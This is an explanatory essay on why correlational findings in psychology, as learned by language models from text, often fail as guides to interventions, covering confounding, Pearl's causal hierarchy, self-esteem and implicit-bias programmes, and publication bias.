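# When an AI model's theory of human psychology justifies intervening on people

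## The difference between predicting people and changing them

People ask AI chatbots for advice about their moods, habits and relationships, and the advice draws on what the underlying language model has learned about psychology from text. Suppose a model has learned that people who keep a journal are happier than people who don't, and it advises an unhappy user who doesn't keep one to start. The correlation doesn't show whether starting a journal would make this user happier, because journal keepers can be happier as a group even if journals didn't make any of them happier.

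Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as the science of the effects of interventions, and stress that it needs assumptions beyond those needed to find associations.

A language model learns its theory of human psychology from text. In the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a vast collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and transcripts. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Later stages use example conversations, people's ratings of replies and tasks with checkable answers to turn this text predictor into an assistant.

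The text about people includes careful reports of experiments, but also surveys, memoirs, advice columns and a lot of loose summary. Grate (2015), in *Why science says it's a good idea to keep a diary*, opens with a comparison between groups ("People who journal are healthier than the rest of us"), then in the next sentence makes a causal claim, that writing has enormous benefits for physical health. Academic psychology can also blur this distinction. Vowels (2022), in *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists*, knows of no theory in psychology or social science that avoids causal language, and complains that researchers test these theories with correlations and then report the results in vague wording that hints at causes.

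### Seeing and doing

An association is a pattern in which two things vary together, for whatever reason. An intervention is an action that sets or changes something from outside. In standard notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the people for whom X happens to be true, such as the proportion of journal keepers who are happy. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y after someone has made X true for everybody.

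*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines do(X) using a model in which each feature of a person's life is the output of a mechanism that takes other features as inputs. Doing X means replacing the mechanism that normally determines X with a fixed value and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. If X is keeping a journal, everyone keeps one, whether or not they have free evenings or an orderly temperament. The treatment effect is the difference in the probability of being happy when everyone keeps a journal and when no one does: P(happy | do(journal)) minus P(happy | do(no journal)). In Pearl's medical example, a complete table of how often each symptom accompanies each disease doesn't show whether getting rid of the symptom would get rid of the disease.

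*Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) gives three causal arrangements that produce a correlation, and any of them could explain the link between journals and happiness. Keeping a journal may make people happier. The causation may be reversed, with happiness making people keep journals, perhaps because miserable people lack the energy. Or a confounder, a common cause of both, may produce the whole correlation while neither one affects the other. In the linear models that psychologists commonly use, purely observational data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

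Selection into the data can create a pattern even when none of the three is at work. Suppose that half of 1,000 people keep a journal, and that half of each group, 250 people, are happy. Every happy journal keeper posts online about their life, but only a fifth of the unhappy journal keepers do. Half of the people without journals post, happy or not. Among those who post, 83% of journal keepers are happy (250 out of 300), compared with 50% of the others. A model trained on the posts would learn a large gap that does not exist in the population.

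### The journal example in numbers

Now suppose that a confounder is responsible. Half of people have stable lives, with steady work, regular hours and few crises. Of these, 80% keep a journal, against 20% of the rest. And 80% of people with stable lives are happy, against 40% of the rest, whether or not they keep a journal. That last clause means that, by stipulation, journals do nothing. In a population of 1,000 the counts are:

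| | People | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable life, journal | 400 | 320 |
| Stable life, no journal | 100 | 80 |
| Unsettled life, journal | 100 | 40 |
| Unsettled life, no journal | 400 | 160 |

Of the 500 people who keep a journal, 360 (72%) are happy, compared with 240 (48%) of the 500 who don't. This gap of 24 percentage points is a good basis for prediction. If only one of two strangers keeps a journal, that person is more likely to be the happy one.

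Now suppose everyone gets a journal. Of the 500 people with stable lives, 80% are still happy, and of the other 500, 40% are, so 600 people are happy, the same number as before. The total would also be 600 if nobody had a journal, so the treatment effect is zero.

If someone has recorded who has a stable life, they can find that zero without touching anybody's journal. They need the adjustment formula:

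P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summing over the values z

Z is the confounder, which here is the type of life a person has. To adjust for it, we calculate how often journal keepers are happy within each type of life, then average those rates using each type's share of the whole population. This gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% for people with journals, and the same for people without. The raw comparison shows a gap only because it weights the same two rates differently for each group. Four fifths of journal keepers have stable lives, so their figure is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. Only one fifth of people without journals have stable lives, so their figure is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%.

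The formula gives the right answer only if Z is a confounder, and the table can't show whether it is. The same counts could arise if Z were "sleeps well" instead of "stable life", and keeping a journal helped people sleep, which made them happier. Journals would then raise happiness by the full 24 points, entirely through better sleep, and adjusting for sleep would remove this real benefit from the estimate. Pearl uses this kind of case to argue against purely statistical definitions of a confounder, because a variable on the path from cause to effect meets the usual definition without confounding anything. Choosing between the two readings requires knowledge about the world, such as that writing in the evening might well improve a person's sleep but is unlikely to get them a steady job.

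Often nobody wrote the confounder down. Vowels gives the example of younger patients who tend to choose surgery and older ones who tend to choose medication; in a dataset without ages, a meaningful comparison of the treatments may be impossible. In the journal case, strike out the stability column and four counts remain: 360 happy and 140 unhappy journal keepers, 240 happy and 260 unhappy others. All of these worlds fit those counts exactly:

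| What is going on | Happy if everyone keeps a journal | Happy if nobody does | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable lives lead to both journals and happiness | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Happy people take up journals | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Journals make people happier | 72% | 48% | +24 points |
| Stable lives lead to both, and journals hurt people with unsettled lives | 52.5% | 60% | −7.5 points |

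In the bottom row's scenario, keeping a journal raises the share of people with stable lives who are happy from 80% to 85%, but lowers it from 40% to 20% among people with unsettled lives, perhaps because they go over their troubles on paper. Of the 260 unhappy people without a journal, 240 have unsettled lives, so the user who asked for help very probably belongs to the group that the advice would harm.

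Statisticians call an effect in this position unidentifiable. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes the general condition, in which two distinct causal models, both compatible with everything assumed so far, produce the same observations but imply different effects. A bigger sample does not help. Pearl points out that a statistician's initial guess about a rate matters less as data accumulate, but a causal assumption matters just as much with a million people as with a thousand. With a million people, we could estimate the 72% and the 48% to a decimal place, but all four rows would still fit the data.

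### The causal hierarchy

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the journal case is the normal situation. Following Judea Pearl, the paper sorts questions into three layers: seeing (what does X tell me about Y?), doing (what if I do X?) and imagining (what if I had acted differently?). Its causal hierarchy theorem shows that the answers at one layer almost never determine all the answers at the next. Even a complete and perfect record of what people are like and how they behave is therefore almost never enough to answer every question about what interventions would do, unless one adds assumptions about what causes what.

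"Almost never" here means that if someone drew a causal system at random, from any smooth distribution over such systems, the probability of drawing one whose layers collapse would be zero. The result is stronger for the step from seeing to doing. Whatever the true system is, another system exists that would generate exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention.

In the paper's worked example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mostly to the resistant patients, whom they recognize by a symptom that only those patients show. Survival is 74% among patients who take the drug and 32% among those who don't, but if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug looks good for everyone because doctors give it mostly to the patients it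 helps. Journals could easily look better than they are for the same reason, if the people who take them up are mostly the people they suit.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. Much of their chapter concerns the assumptions that do allow one to infer effects from observations, and the adjustment formula is one product of that work. But Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, showed that assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions are statistically unverifiable in principle. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion using a different formalism. Such assumptions must connect the world left alone with the world under intervention, so data collected without intervening cannot test them, and anyone who relies on them needs a convincing argument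 for them instead.

Knowing one person very well does not necessarily show how an intervention would affect them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines a version of this problem for a single individual, in which rival causal models fit the whole history equally well but predict different effects from an intervention. A chatbot with months of a user's messages may likewise be unable to tell from them which causal model of the user is correct.

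A language model may still be able to know what effect keeping a journal has, because its training text includes reports of experiments. An experiment's result is information about the effect of an intervention, even if the model only has it as text. The theorem rules out concluding that journals make people happier from text about how happy journal keepers are alone, however much of it the model is trained on.

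A randomised trial provides the missing information directly. The experimenter assigns the journals at random, so stability, temperament and anything else nobody recorded cannot affect who gets one, and the groups differ on average only in the treatment. In the invented population, about half of each group would have stable lives, about 60% of each group would be happy, and the estimated effect would be near zero. This would work even if the experimenter had never thought of stability. Vowels notes that trials can be expensive, impractical or unethical. For example, researchers cannot force people to smoke in order to study cancer.

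### How a psychological claim can fail as a guide to action

When a model recommends X based on a claim that "people with X do better", the recommendation can go wrong in four separate ways. Evidence that rules out one of them may not rule out the others.

The pattern may not be real. Small samples can produce links by chance, and some well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate when other teams repeated the study. Experiments can have this problem too. In expressive writing, the best-studied relative of the ordinary journal, people spend several short sessions exploring their deepest thoughts and feelings about a difficult experience. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, report that the method has produced impressive results that have been difficult to replicate.

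The pattern could also be real but not causal, as in the invented population. *Investigating the Use of Electronic Well-being Diaries Completed Within a Psychoeducation Program* gives some reason to suspect this. In its study of 1,124 university students, those who completed the most diaries already had the highest well-being at the start, before the diaries could have affected it. The diaries may still have done some good, but anyone who compared students only at the end of the course would credit the diaries with a difference that already existed.

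A factor can also be a real cause that no one can change directly. In the invented population, a stable life adds 40 percentage points to a person's chance of being happy, if it is the cause it appears to be, but a chatbot can't give a user a stable life. Actions that might make someone's life more stable, such as changing jobs or leaving a partner, also change a great deal else, so their effects are not the effect of stability. Programmes to raise self-esteem face a similar difficulty. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the do operator makes sense as a general construct. Even if it does, "do(stable life)" does not yet specify an action that anyone could carry out.

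Even do(journal) overstates what a chatbot can do, because a chatbot can recommend a journal but can't make the user write in it. Waldorp and colleagues distinguish a hard intervention, which takes complete control of a variable, from a soft one, which leaves the other influences on it in place. The notation do(journal) describes a hard intervention. Advice is soft because whatever kept the user from writing before is still there after the suggestion. On the students' course, where the diary was a set task, 93% of students completed it in week 1 and 72% in week 3. A passing recommendation from a chatbot would presumably do worse. The treatment effect that matters for the model's decision is therefore the effect of *recommending* a journal, and if writing helps, a trial in which everyone wrote as instructed would overstate it.

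Finally, an effect can be causal and achievable but still too small to bother with, or absent in the people concerned. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which expressive writing reduced symptoms by 0.12 standard deviations in healthy people and people with symptoms too mild for a diagnosis. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did the writing would have milder symptoms than about 55% of the untreated group. The benefit also appeared only after a delay.

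Writing about pleasant things may work better. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025), a review of 51 studies, found fairly consistent gains in well-being and positive mood, but less consistent results for stress, anxiety and physical health. It also found signs that the benefit depends on who is writing, and it rated the quality of every study as poor or fair.

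The review *Effects of COVID-19 Mental Health Interventions Among Children, Adolescents, and Adults* includes one of the more discouraging trials, which compared five expressive writing sessions with no intervention during the pandemic. None of the 12 outcomes favoured the writing, and 3 showed a large, statistically significant advantage for the people who had not written. The reviewers judged the trial to have a high risk of bias, so it is weak evidence that writing does harm, but it is still a reason to take the bottom row of the table of possible worlds seriously. The fact that journal keepers are happier is almost no additional evidence that writing helps. Based on these trials and reviews, a model could fairly tell the unhappy user that some people find writing helps a little and that it is fine to stop if it doesn't.

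## Why a psychological trait may not be something one can change to get a result

Pupils with high self-esteem tend to get better grades. From the 1970s onwards, many American schools therefore tried to raise pupils' self-esteem, expecting their grades to improve.

Self-esteem is the value people place on themselves, whether or not anyone else would agree. *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* (Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the evidence on what it does for people. For school performance, the review relied most on a 1982 meta-analysis of 128 studies with more than 200,000 participants. The average correlation between self-esteem and performance was between 0.21 and 0.26, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.24, if both follow a bell curve, about 58% of pupils with above-average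 self-esteem also perform above average, compared with 42% of other pupils.

In 1986 the California assemblyman John Vasconcellos persuaded the state's governor to fund a task force on self-esteem, at $245,000 a year. Vasconcellos argued that raising self-esteem would help with crime, teenage pregnancy, drug abuse, school failure and pollution. He also hoped it would help balance the state budget, because people with high self-esteem earn more and so pay more tax. But he knew only how likely people with high self-esteem are to earn a lot, P(high earnings | high self-esteem), and not how likely people would be to earn a lot if the state raised their self-esteem, P(high earnings | do(high self-esteem)).

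The task force recruited scholars to survey the research, and their book came out in 1989. Neil Smelser, one of its editors, admitted that the associations between self-esteem and social problems were disappointingly low in every chapter. He still maintained that low self-esteem was a powerful cause of these problems, adding "We all know this to be true", and the programmes continued.

Studies that follow the same pupils for years give slightly better evidence about causes than a single survey, because causes come before their effects. In one study described by Baumeister and colleagues, of nearly 1,900 boys, the estimated path from grades to later self-esteem was 0.15, while the path from self-esteem to later grades was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. In another, which followed more than 700 children from age 4 to 15, the researchers concluded that ability and social class explained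 both self-esteem and achievement. These studies gave some evidence for reverse causation and for a confounder, but very little for the theory behind the programmes. As of 2003, the reviewers found no good evidence that boosting pupils' self-esteem improved their schoolwork.

The reviewers did credit self-esteem with helping people persist after failure. They were also persuaded that it makes people happier, although they conceded that the research had not clearly established this. They warned that the usual test, whether self-esteem predicts later grades among pupils with the same earlier grades, is strict. If self-esteem helped to produce those earlier grades, the test misses part of its effect, as adjusting for sleep did in the journal example. An experiment avoids this problem.

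### Raising self-esteem by email

Experiments were rare because people believed in the self-esteem programmes. Teachers thought it cruel to withhold them from some pupils for the sake of a control group. Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues ran one of the few experiments, hoping the intervention would work, and reported it in *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students* (2007).

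The researchers invited students who had scored below 80% on the first exam in a large psychology course. Ninety joined and 86 finished. Every week for six weeks, each student received an email with a review question. A third of them, chosen at random, received only the question. Another third also got a message about taking responsibility for their grades, and the rest got one about keeping up their self-esteem. The first self-esteem message said that students with high self-esteem get better grades and ended "Hold your head—and your self–esteem—high," in effect asking students to act on the correlation.

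Among students who had started with a D or an F, the scores of those who got the self-esteem messages fell from 57% on the first exam to 38% on the final, while scores in the other two groups did not change. The C students' scores fell slightly in all three groups.

The last email also asked students how they felt about themselves. Among the 69 who replied, self-esteem had a correlation of 0.34 with the first exam grade and 0.26 with the final one. The questionnaires and final grades alone would therefore have shown the familiar link, at about its usual strength, in the same class where an attempt to use it seems to have backfired. Once the researchers allowed for the first grade, the correlation with the final grade dropped to 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, so students who felt good about themselves did better on the final mostly because they had already been doing better.

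The evidence for this large, 19-point fall is weak. Each group had only about 15 D and F students, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. The finding also relies on a three-way interaction, meaning that the change between exams differed by type of email, and that difference depended on the student's starting grade. The interaction's p-value was 0.05, so if no such interaction existed, chance would still produce one at least this strong about one time in 20.

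The emails may not even have raised self-esteem. On a five-point scale, the self-esteem group averaged 4.3 and the group that received only review questions averaged 3.9, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Seventeen students skipped the self-esteem questions, and 70% of the self-esteem group who answered gave themselves the top score, which left little room to detect a rise.

The experiment has not been properly replicated. An earlier review by Baumeister and colleagues describes what appears to be the same experiment, under an earlier citation, and Baumeister co-wrote both papers. Forsyth and colleagues thought it would be unethical to repeat the study without first removing the risk to students. The true effect may well be much smaller than 19 points, or zero. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that raising self-esteem raises grades, and it gives some reason to doubt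 that encouragement is always harmless.

If the harm is real, one explanation is that self-esteem is normally a reward for studying, so students who are given it anyway have less reason to study. This is speculation, but it shows how a trait associated with success could lead to failure when someone else supplies it.

### Implicit bias

Psychologists use implicit measures to detect attitudes without asking about them, for instance by timing how quickly someone sorts words and faces into categories. If a person is slower when Black faces share a response key with pleasant words than when white faces do, psychologists often interpret the delay as a sign of an automatic association. Scores on such tasks correlate weakly with behaviour, with average correlations ranging from 0.10 to 0.28 across published meta-analyses. Many researchers hoped that changing these associations would make people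 discriminate less.

Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether changing people's scores on implicit measures also changes their behaviour. About two thirds of the studies concerned relations between social groups, and others dealt with problems such as addiction. The procedures that worked changed implicit scores by 0.14 to 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a neutral procedure. Behaviour hardly changed, and even procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by only 0.10 standard deviations, which the researchers call trivial. The one larger effect on behaviour, 0.39, came from six procedures that made participants feel threatened, which had no detectable effect on implicit scores.

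The researchers also looked for mediation. A variable mediates an effect if the action changes the variable and the variable then changes the outcome. To estimate this, one multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

A procedure's indirect effect on behaviour through the implicit score depends on how far the procedure moves the score and how strongly the score is associated with behaviour among people who had the same procedure. Forscher and colleagues had the data to estimate this effect for 63 samples, and could not distinguish it from zero.

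That finding is weaker than it sounds. In these experiments the correlation between implicit scores and behaviour was only 0.09. If we use that as a rough value for b, a procedure that moves the score by 0.23 should change behaviour by about 0.02 standard deviations through this route, which is very hard to detect. Noise in the implicit tasks makes b look smaller than it is. In some procedures, the experimenters also told participants to fake their answers, which moved the score without changing the association.

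A deeper weakness is that researchers randomly assign people to the procedure but don't randomly assign changes in the implicit score, so b is an ordinary observed association, subject to the usual confounding. Most confounding would exaggerate mediation, according to Forscher and colleagues, but some could hide it. For example, the procedure might also change a second mental state that pushes behaviour the other way.

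The direct result, that the procedures barely changed behaviour, depends only on random assignment, not on these assumptions. Noise in the implicit tasks can't explain it. Poor measures of behaviour might explain it, and many of the studies recorded only a single act, such as how near a participant chose to sit to a Black person. The result also provides little evidence about long programmes, since only 3% of the samples used a procedure that took more than one session.

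Evidence on newly formed attitudes is more encouraging. In a 2012 experiment that Forscher and colleagues discuss, Smith, Ratliff and Nosek randomly told people that an unfamiliar policy proposal came from Democrats or from Republicans. Implicit attitudes fully accounted for the party label's effect on people's stated opinions, even five days later. But the outcome was an opinion, and participants had no history with the proposals. An association held since childhood may be much harder to change.

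Forscher and colleagues raise the possibility that automatic associations are like scars, which a person's social environment leaves and which do little by themselves. If so, implicit scores could still help predict how common discrimination is in a population, but a programme to change the scores would achieve little. It would make more sense to change the environment.

### Actions that change several mental states at once

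Both cases share a problem that the philosopher Markus Eronen has analysed in several papers. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, point out that an experiment can show that X causes Y only if the intervention on X doesn't also affect Y by another route. But psychologists can't change a single feeling directly. They have to use words, pictures or tasks, which nearly always change several things together. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. Their example is a feeling of lost control, which no one currently knows how to produce without also changing motivation, attention or anxiety.

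Forsyth's emails look fat-handed, in that a message aimed at one trait may also have changed another. Students who got the self-esteem messages also reported more control over their grades than students who got only review questions (4.8 against 4.3 out of 5). Students who got the messages about control averaged 4.5, which was not reliably different from either group. These averages come from two-question scales that Forsyth and colleagues advise reading with caution, but they are what one would expect from a fat-handed intervention.

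In the simplest case, where effects just add up, the effect of an action is a sum over all the mental states it touches:

effect of the action = Σ (change in state i × effect of state i on the outcome)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each standard deviation of self-esteem adds 2 marks to a student's grade, and that an email raises self-esteem by half a standard deviation, for a gain of 1 mark. If the same email also makes the student feel less need to study, and this lowers the grade by 6 marks, the student ends up 5 marks worse off even though the higher self-esteem helped. So even if the drop from 57% to 38% was real, it shows the effect of sending those emails, not that self-esteem is bad for grades.

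Inferring an intervention's effect from a trait's effect is just as hard as the reverse. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal inference on human behaviour* that even if researchers knew the exact effect of happiness on health, they still wouldn't know the effect of a self-help workshop, exercise or a magic happiness pill. Each would have its own side effects, and the happiness it produced might affect health differently.

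*Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) gives an efficient method for learning causes even when each action affects a random set of variables. Among other things, the method assumes that the experimenter knows roughly how likely each action is to affect different variables, and can see afterwards which ones it affected. The first assumption is often reasonable for gene editing, because the DNA sequence of the target suggests which other genes the edit might affect. Psychologists have no comparable way to predict what else a sentence of encouragement might affect.

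People who intervene on a psychological trait can't easily check afterwards what they changed, because they know mental states only through measures such as questionnaires. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, argues that a questionnaire measures something only if that thing causes the answers, and that many psychological terms don't refer to a single thing. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt them or that they drift off topic. These problems probably have different causes and may need different remedies, but patients can report them all by ticking the same box. Similarly, Baumeister and colleagues point out that people who score high on self-esteem include some who calmly accept their good qualities and others who are narcissistic or defensive. The goal of raising self-esteem doesn't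 specify which of these to produce.

Even if a trait causes an outcome, an intervention may not change the trait enough to get the desired result. *The role of psychosocial well-being and emotion-driven impulsiveness in food choices* estimates how European adolescents' taste for sweet and fatty food depends on their tendency to act rashly when upset. To move from the high to the low category, an adolescent's impulsiveness score would have to fall by at least 9 points on average. The only trial in adolescents that the researchers knew of, in which all the participants were overweight, combined therapy, exercise and dietary advice and lowered scores by about 3 points. The participants' body mass index also fell, but exercise and dietary advice alone could have caused that.

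### Averages and individuals

The same action also affects people differently. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* gives the example of an experiment in which everyone in one group watches the same frightening video. They start with different levels of anxiety and react differently, so they also end with different levels. If the experimenter labels the whole group "high anxiety", the label describes the video they watched more than how anxious each person is.

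The same message can also help some students and harm others. If 60 students out of 100 gain 5 marks and 40 lose 5, the average gain is 1 mark. A large trial would report this average correctly, although no student gained 1 mark. Bailey and colleagues note that an average effect could apply to a small subgroup or to no individual at all. Researchers can compare subgroups, as Forsyth's team did with C students versus D and F students, but only if someone recorded the characteristic that matters. They never see how the same student does both with and without the message.

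An adviser who knows only the average therefore can't tell a particular user which group they are in.

### People react to the theory

People, unlike electrons, often respond to how they are described. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where a classification changes the people it covers, and experts then have to revise it to fit them. One of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients and therapists learned what the condition was supposed to look like, and the typical patient came to have many more personalities than earlier patients had.

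Advice can change correlations in a similar way. Bailey and colleagues note that when health recommendations change, the link between a recommended habit, such as taking vitamins, and good health sometimes changes too. The likely reason is that health-conscious people, who were healthier anyway, are the quickest to follow recommendations. If chatbots recommended journals to millions of people and the most organised took the advice, journal keepers would soon look even better than before, whether or not keeping a journal helped.

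The self-esteem movement may have changed what self-esteem scores mean. Forsyth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the median male college student of about 1995 had higher self-esteem than 86% of his counterparts in 1968. They add that it is unclear whether young people had come to think better of themselves or had only become more willing to rate themselves highly on a questionnaire. If they had only become more willing, a given score no longer meant what it did when researchers first linked it to grades. Forsyth and colleagues also note that scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell over the same period, and they take this to fit their own result. But two trends over the same decades are very weak evidence that one caused the other.

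Labels can also affect individuals. A chatbot that tells a user they have "low self-esteem" has already intervened, before giving any advice. The user may be relieved to have a name for the problem, or may start to see every ordinary doubt as a symptom.

### Where psychological interventions do work

Psychological treatments can still change outcomes people care about. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a meta-analysis of pain treatments, pooled 19 of the larger trials of psychological and behavioural treatments, with 2,085 participants. Treated patients did 0.34 standard deviations better than the comparison groups on the simpler outcome measures. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient did better than about 63% of the comparison group. The benefit on broader measures was 0.20 standard deviations.

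These treatments are surely fat-handed. They may change fear, attention, expectations and daily activity all at once. This matters much less here, because the researchers tested the whole treatment on the outcome that patients wanted to improve, and they could learn whether it helped without knowing which mental state caused the improvement. Eronen and Bringmann accept that when researchers manipulate something external, such as a drug or a set of teaching materials, a psychological experiment is in principle no harder to interpret than an experiment in another field.

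Anyone who wants to shorten a treatment or turn it into a chatbot's tip needs to know which part of it works, because they might otherwise leave that part out. *How do psychological treatments work?* therefore recommends studying mediators inside randomised trials, and says researchers must first decide whether a therapy is a single unit or a collection of procedures that each work in their own way.

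Some evidence suggests that changing a particular belief can also raise grades. Forsyth and colleagues describe 1980s studies in which Wilson and Linville convinced college students that most of their peers had improved their grades over time. Compared with a control group, these students were less likely to drop out, and their grades rose. In 1987 Noel, Forsyth and Kelley encouraged students failing a psychology course to blame their effort and motivation instead of a difficult test, and those students also finished with higher grades than a control group.

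Forsyth's later team based their emails about responsibility on the 1987 messages, and the emails did not improve grades. The team suspects that email was too weak a way to change the belief. The questionnaire results fit that explanation, since students who got the emails did not report reliably more control than students who got only review questions. So it may well be possible to improve grades by changing this belief, and the emails may have failed because they didn't change it. The belief is also a more promising target than self-esteem in general, because thinking that effort decides grades gives a student a reason to study, which learning to feel fine about a D may not.

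## How published findings overstate what interventions do

Randomised trials deal with confounding, but published trials are not a fair sample of all the trials researchers run. Journals prefer positive, statistically significant results, and researchers often don't write up the others. Because of this publication bias, even a collection of flawless experiments can exaggerate an intervention's effect. People and language models that learn about the intervention from published studies can therefore overestimate its effect.

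### The significance filter

Suppose a reminder letter raises the share of people who get a flu vaccination from 20% to 21%, a true effect of 1 percentage point. Many teams test the letter, each with about 1,450 people per group. By chance, a few more or fewer people in each group get vaccinated, so the teams' estimates differ. The standard error, the typical size of these chance errors, is 1.5 points. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on 1 point, with about two thirds between −0.5 and 2.5.

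By the usual convention, a positive result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means at least 2.94 points. An estimate that exactly matches the true effect of 1 point is therefore not significant. Chance must raise an estimate at least 1.94 points above the true effect to make it significant, which happens in about 98 of every 1,000 trials. If journals publish only these results, the average published estimate is 3.65 points.

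The 3.65 comes from the formula for the average of the part of a bell curve that lies above a cut-off:

published average = θ + σ × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), where c = (1.96σ − θ) / σ

Here θ is the true effect, σ is the standard error, and c is how many standard errors above θ an estimate must be for journals to publish it. φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve beyond c, which is the share of trials that journals publish. With θ = 1, σ = 1.5 and c = 1.29, the height is 0.173 and the area is 0.098, so the published average is 1 + 1.5 × 0.173 / 0.098, or 3.65.

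The same formula gives the results for a letter that does nothing, and for much larger trials:

| True effect | Standard error | Share of trials published | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5 points | 10% | 3.65 points |
| 0 | 1.5 points | 2.5% | 3.51 points |
| 1 point | 0.3 points | 92% | 1.05 points |

The published average is almost the same whether the letter works a little or not at all. A useless letter would lead to fewer papers, but readers can't learn much from counting them without knowing how many trials took place. The problem nearly disappears in trials with 25 times as many people, as in the bottom row. The filter distorts the published average most when small studies look for small effects.

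Suppose a model learned about the letter from the 98 published papers, all of them honest and competent. The 98 experiments agree completely, and if the model pooled them in the standard way, it would estimate that letters raise vaccination by 3.65 percentage points, give or take 0.3. It would then predict that a million letters would lead to 36,500 extra vaccinations, when the true number is 10,000. If the same money could pay for 20,000 vaccinations in some other way, the model would wrongly recommend the letters.

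The model's training data probably also covers publication bias, and the model could lower the estimate to account for it. But the right correction depends on how many trials went unpublished and what their results were, and the published papers don't contain that information.

### How often published findings hold up

If journals filter results in this way, repeat studies should find smaller effects than the originals, and many should find none. The largest recent test comes from SCORE, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA funded to find out how reliable social science is. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) used new data to try to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

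Of the 164 papers, 49% replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Another 40% gave no significant result, and 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern. When each claim is counted separately, 55% replicated. The 58 psychology papers replicated at about the same rate as the rest. Small replication samples can't easily explain the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

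The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, so this is a drop from about 6% to 1%.

Tyner's team also listed the results in 200 papers, significant or not. Of the 3,066 results, 90% were significant. Researchers whose claims hold up about half the time are unlikely to be right in nine tests out of ten, so they presumably left much of what they tried out of the papers.

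The 49% success rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 29% to 75%. The 75% comes from pooling each replication with its original and testing whether the combined result is significant, which is generous because the original had already been selected for significance. The 29% comes from testing whether the original estimate lies within the replication's margin of error. This test is more relevant to someone using a published number as a forecast, although it also fails papers whose replications found a much larger effect. That was rare, since the replication effect was smaller than the original in 80% of papers.

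A replication can fail even when the original finding was right, either by chance or because the new study differed from the old one in some way that mattered. The team also couldn't replicate everything it had selected, and skipped studies that were impractical to repeat. But earlier projects with other samples also found that about half of findings replicate and that effects shrink by about half, so the overall pattern is fairly well supported.

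Other SCORE teams reanalysed the original data instead of collecting new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that at least five independent analysts worked on each of 100 papers, making their own reasonable choices about method. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time and found no effect or an unclear one 24% of the time. A researcher with several reasonable analyses to choose from can pick the one that gives a significant result, perhaps without noticing, so selection for significant results can happen within a single study as well as between studies.

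### Can anyone tell in advance which claims will hold?

If a model could tell which findings would replicate, it could ignore the others. People can do this to some extent. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports two SCORE projects, one in which people bet on replications and one in which small groups discussed each claim before giving a probability. In both projects, a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers checked these forecasts against only 37 replications, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

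SCORE's AI systems did worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe three systems they built to predict how experts would rate each claim. The systems matched the experts' ratings modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

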